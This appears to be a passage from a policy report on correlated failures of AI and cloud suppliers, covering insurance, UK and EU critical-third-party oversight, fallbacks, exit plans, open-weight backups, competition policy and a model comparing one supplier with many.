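The most obvious source of b is a shared cloud, since an outage in one region can take down two developers that both rent computers there. Shared software is another source, because one faulty update or urgent patch can reach both suppliers in the same week. Shared training data can lead both models to the same wrong answer, though it does not cause outages. Tests of hundreds of models have found such agreement to be common. A standby model is little use against wrong answers anyway, because nothing prompts the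 customer to switch to it.

Customers can also create a common cause of failure by all choosing the same backup. For example, two suppliers might each serve half of a market and have 30% more capacity than they normally need. If one fails and all its customers switch at once, the other has room for less than a third of the extra work and may fail too. A customer that tested the switch when demand was low would not have found this problem.

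The switch to a backup may fail. If it fails one time in ten, the 9.5 hours in the table become about 17. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). With that arrangement, the backup is already carrying live traffic when something breaks, but the company has to pay for and maintain more than one set of systems all year.

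*The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, warns companies against judging their risk by how many suppliers they have. It separates "concentration risk", when products use the same model or cloud, from "correlation risk", when products without a common supplier make similar mistakes. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study supports the claim that b is above zero but does not show whether b is 1% or 50%.

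### What insurance can cover

Insurers have a direct interest in b. An insurer might have 100 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, five or more clients claim in about one year in 290. If all the failures come from one shared model, all 100 clients claim in one year in 100, and the insurer owes $100 million. The average loss is $1 million a year in both cases, so the insurer can't tell from the average how much money to hold in reserve.

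Insurers usually limit their risk by spreading policies over many places and industries. *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* (Si, 2026) explains that this does not work when organisations everywhere use functionally identical AI infrastructure. The Zurich study suggests that especially large losses may need schemes shared between governments and insurers, like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

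Insurance could at least give a warning, because rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions would be early signs that insurers no longer considered the risk manageable, according to the Zurich study. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Insurers may think the risk is manageable, or they may not yet have had a large claim.

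### Oversight of critical third parties

A bank can ask a cloud provider how it tests its updates, but it can rarely insist on a change. Financial regulators had a similar problem because they supervised banks but not their suppliers. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that, without more direct oversight, growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament responded with the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which allows the Treasury to designate a "critical third party", a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

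The Treasury consults the supplier and the regulators before it decides, and makes the designation through regulations. It also tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because stricter rules apply to those. The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, though the timetable is flexible. The regulators can later recommend that the Treasury remove a supplier from the list.

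The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the supplier together. They can require it to test itself against scenarios, assess its own resilience and report incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They can also order a review by an outside expert. These duties could reduce both p and the length of outages, but they do not require any bank to find a second supplier.

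The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their contracts for technology services. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use those registers to find the suppliers the sector depends on most, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The registers give the EU a record of who buys from whom, which researchers on AI concentration lack. But the registers show a firm's direct suppliers best, and many firms get their AI inside another company's product.

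The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them. Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November too. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) that some providers missing from the list arguably met the criteria. It also argued that supervisors could watch the providers' own suppliers more closely through the subcontracting rules.

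Neither that first EU list nor the UK's list includes a stand-alone AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026, and on 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and the financial technology suppliers Form3, Bottomline and Broadridge. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole.

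In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as the use of AI grew.

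How much this omission matters depends on where a failure begins. If a bank uses a model that runs in an Amazon data centre, the regulators can examine how Amazon would recover from a power cut there. They have no authority to examine the developer's sign-in service, which failed at OpenAI on 25 July 2026, or a change to the model that makes its answers worse.

Another limit of BlackRock's designation is that it gives regulators no obvious way to make customers of the firm's Aladdin platform reach different judgements. Aladdin is one of the risk-management products that Daníelsson and his co-authors expected to make financial firms more alike. The regime concerns resilience, so oversight can help keep Aladdin running, but synchronised selling would happen while the platform was working perfectly.

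Designation could even increase concentration if banks took it as an endorsement. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, wrote to Parliament that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Financial firms also remain fully responsible for managing their own suppliers.

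### Why AI can slip past existing rules

British financial firms must already identify their important services, set the longest disruption that each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. These rules cover AI systems that support those services, just as they cover any other technology. *The AI Resilience Gap*, by Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford, argues that the problem lies in practice, because many firms do not apply the rules to their AI.

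He blames this partly on how firms divide the work. One team checks whether a model is fair, accurate and well documented, another prepares for disruptions, and the two seldom share a list of systems. A firm can therefore vet a model carefully but have no plan for what to do if it becomes unavailable.

The usual limits are also measured in hours of downtime, but a model can get worse without any downtime. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application on time, but the scores become less and less accurate. He recommends that firms also set a minimum level of correctness and check it by regularly sending the model test cases with known answers.

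Such a check works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If an update causes an error in one case in 50, a set of 500 test cases will almost certainly reveal it. If the error occurs in one case in 5,000, like the missing allergy, the same set has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. A hospital would need about 15,000 relevant cases to have a 95% chance of including one. A developer or a regulator could build and share a set that large, but no single hospital is likely to do so.

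Shelby gives little evidence for his argument. He works through three hypothetical systems but does not count how many real firms fall short. The Bank of England and FCA survey partly supports him. When asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% of respondents chose applying the principles of model risk management to vendors' models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence. These answers show that firms find the work hard, but they don't show that firms have failed to do it.

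### Manual fallbacks and exit plans

Many firms list human staff as their fallback for AI. Shelby argues that this counts only if the staff are still there, still know how to do the job, and practise it often enough. In one of his examples, a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions but has kept its contact centre. The chatbot can fail safely as long as the centre can take the calls, but each year that nothing goes wrong, the firm will be tempted to shrink the centre. In another, a bank replaced its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scrapped them, so it has nothing to go back to.

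Keeping people in reserve reduces the savings that justified adopting the AI. If a chatbot does the work of 80 out of 100 agents, a firm that keeps 40 of those 80 gives up half the saving and can handle only 60% of the calls in an outage. It makes more sense to keep staff for the few calls that cannot wait, such as reports of stolen cards, and let the rest queue.

Exit plans deal with slower losses, such as a bankruptcy, a sharp price rise or the retirement of a model. A good plan names a replacement, and the customer keeps its prompts and test cases in a form that would work with another model. Software that sits between the product and the model can make the change easier. But staff may need weeks to test the new model, so an exit plan is little help in a six-hour outage.

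Exit plans are meant for events like the US restrictions of June 2026. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) asked whether Britain was ready to lose access to the latest technology. The restrictions also revealed a common cause of failure that engineers may overlook. Two American developers with separate clouds, software and training data are still subject to the same government. A European bank that uses one as the backup for the other is protected against most technical failures but not against a government order that covers both.

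Firms can test these plans by switching off the AI and seeing what happens. A bank can do that alone, but its test cannot reveal that forty banks have the same backup. To discover that, a regulator would have to tell all the banks to switch to their backups on the same day, or at least collect their plans and add up the demand on each backup supplier. Collecting the plans is much cheaper and does not risk causing an outage.

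### Open-weight models on local computers

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep using it if its developer goes bankrupt, a government restricts access or a cloud region fails. The hospital also decides when the model changes, so it can test a new version before doctors use it.

The hospital may well have more downtime than a large supplier, because it has fewer engineers and perhaps only one server. This matters less if the local model is only a backup. If the main supplier is down 1% of the time and the local server is down 3% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down together for about 2.6 hours a year. A commercial backup that is down only 1% of the time, but shares 10% of its failures with the main supplier, leaves the hospital with neither for about 9.5 hours a year. The local server is therefore the better backup, despite being less reliable, because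 its failures are unrelated to the main supplier's, provided that a fault in the hospital's own network does not cut off both.

Running a model locally does not remove the flaws that all its copies share, and attackers can study the published model for as long as they like. Small hospitals that cannot afford a suitable server could share one, but a failure of that server would then affect all of them.

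The weaker performance of open-weight models may not matter in an emergency, except in work that needs the strongest model available.

### Competition policy

Competition authorities can block mergers and forbid contract terms that make it hard to leave a supplier. Both could lower the chance that two customers share one. If a company with a share s of the market buys a company with a share t, that chance rises by

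2st

When two companies with market shares of 20% each merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises by eight percentage points. When a company with a 30% share buys a start-up with 2%, the index rises by only 1.2 points, so an authority that looked at present market shares would have little reason to object. The greater loss may be the large competitor that the start-up would have become. Nobody can measure that loss at the time of the purchase, which makes it hard to act on Bengio's warning about small rivals.

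Merger control also does not lower the cost of training a leading model. If four companies are at the frontier and the market can support only three, blocking a merger between two of them may just mean that one of the four closes. Merger control is more likely to help where entry is cheap, as in the business of running open-weight models for customers.

The trade body techUK argues that British finance does not need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice, according to Wraight. Choice protects a bank against high prices and a supplier's collapse, but it reduces correlated failure only if different banks choose differently. Each bank has good reasons to pick the cheapest or most capable model, as its rivals do, and gets no financial reward for being different. A regulator could create a reason to differ, for instance by requiring stronger fallbacks from firms that use the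 most popular supplier, but that might push some firms towards a worse supplier.

### A few strong suppliers or many

Some of these remedies conflict. Audits, security teams and direct oversight are easiest to provide at a few large suppliers, while competition policy and backups work by spreading customers across more suppliers. A large supplier can afford engineers around the clock and may fail less often than a small one. But it is also a more rewarding target, because an attacker who breaks in once can reach all its customers.

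A simple model shows what each side has to assume. Compare one supplier for a whole sector with n suppliers that have equal shares, and let b be the share of failures that hit all n at once. Suppose that losing a fraction x of the sector does harm in proportion to xᵏ. If k is 1, losing half the sector is half as bad as losing all of it. If k is 2, it is only a quarter as bad. For the single supplier to do less harm overall, each of the small ones must fail more often than it does, by a factor of at least

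1 / (b + (1 − b)n¹⁻ᵏ)

The model ignores separate failures that happen to overlap. With four small suppliers, the factors are:

| How harm grows | b = 0 | b = 10% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss is especially bad (k = 2) | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| In proportion to the loss (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A partial loss is already very bad (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Card payments probably belong in the top row. Most shoppers can use another card or cash if one bank's system refuses every payment, but many shops can hardly trade if every bank's system does. The case for many suppliers depends on how separate they are. To be the safer choice, a single supplier would have to be four times as reliable as each of four fully independent ones, but only 1.6 times as reliable if half of the four suppliers' failures come from a cloud they share.

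Discharge summaries are closer to the middle row, because doctors at one hospital can type theirs whether or not another hospital's drafting tool is working. All the hospitals might reasonably choose the most reliable tool. The bottom row fits services where losing a few sites is already a disaster, such as emergency departments in a city with no spare beds. One supplier could be the better choice for these services even if it failed somewhat more often than each of the four.

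An organisation can therefore need different arrangements for different tasks and kinds of failure. A bank might use the market leader for customer letters but require two unrelated systems for payments. When planning for security flaws, it would also have to consider how much more often attackers target the leader.

Regulators could estimate some of these numbers from the incident reports that critical third parties send to the UK authorities. After a few years, the reports should show how often each supplier fails and which failures coincide. They will cover an AI developer only if the Treasury designates it as a critical third party.
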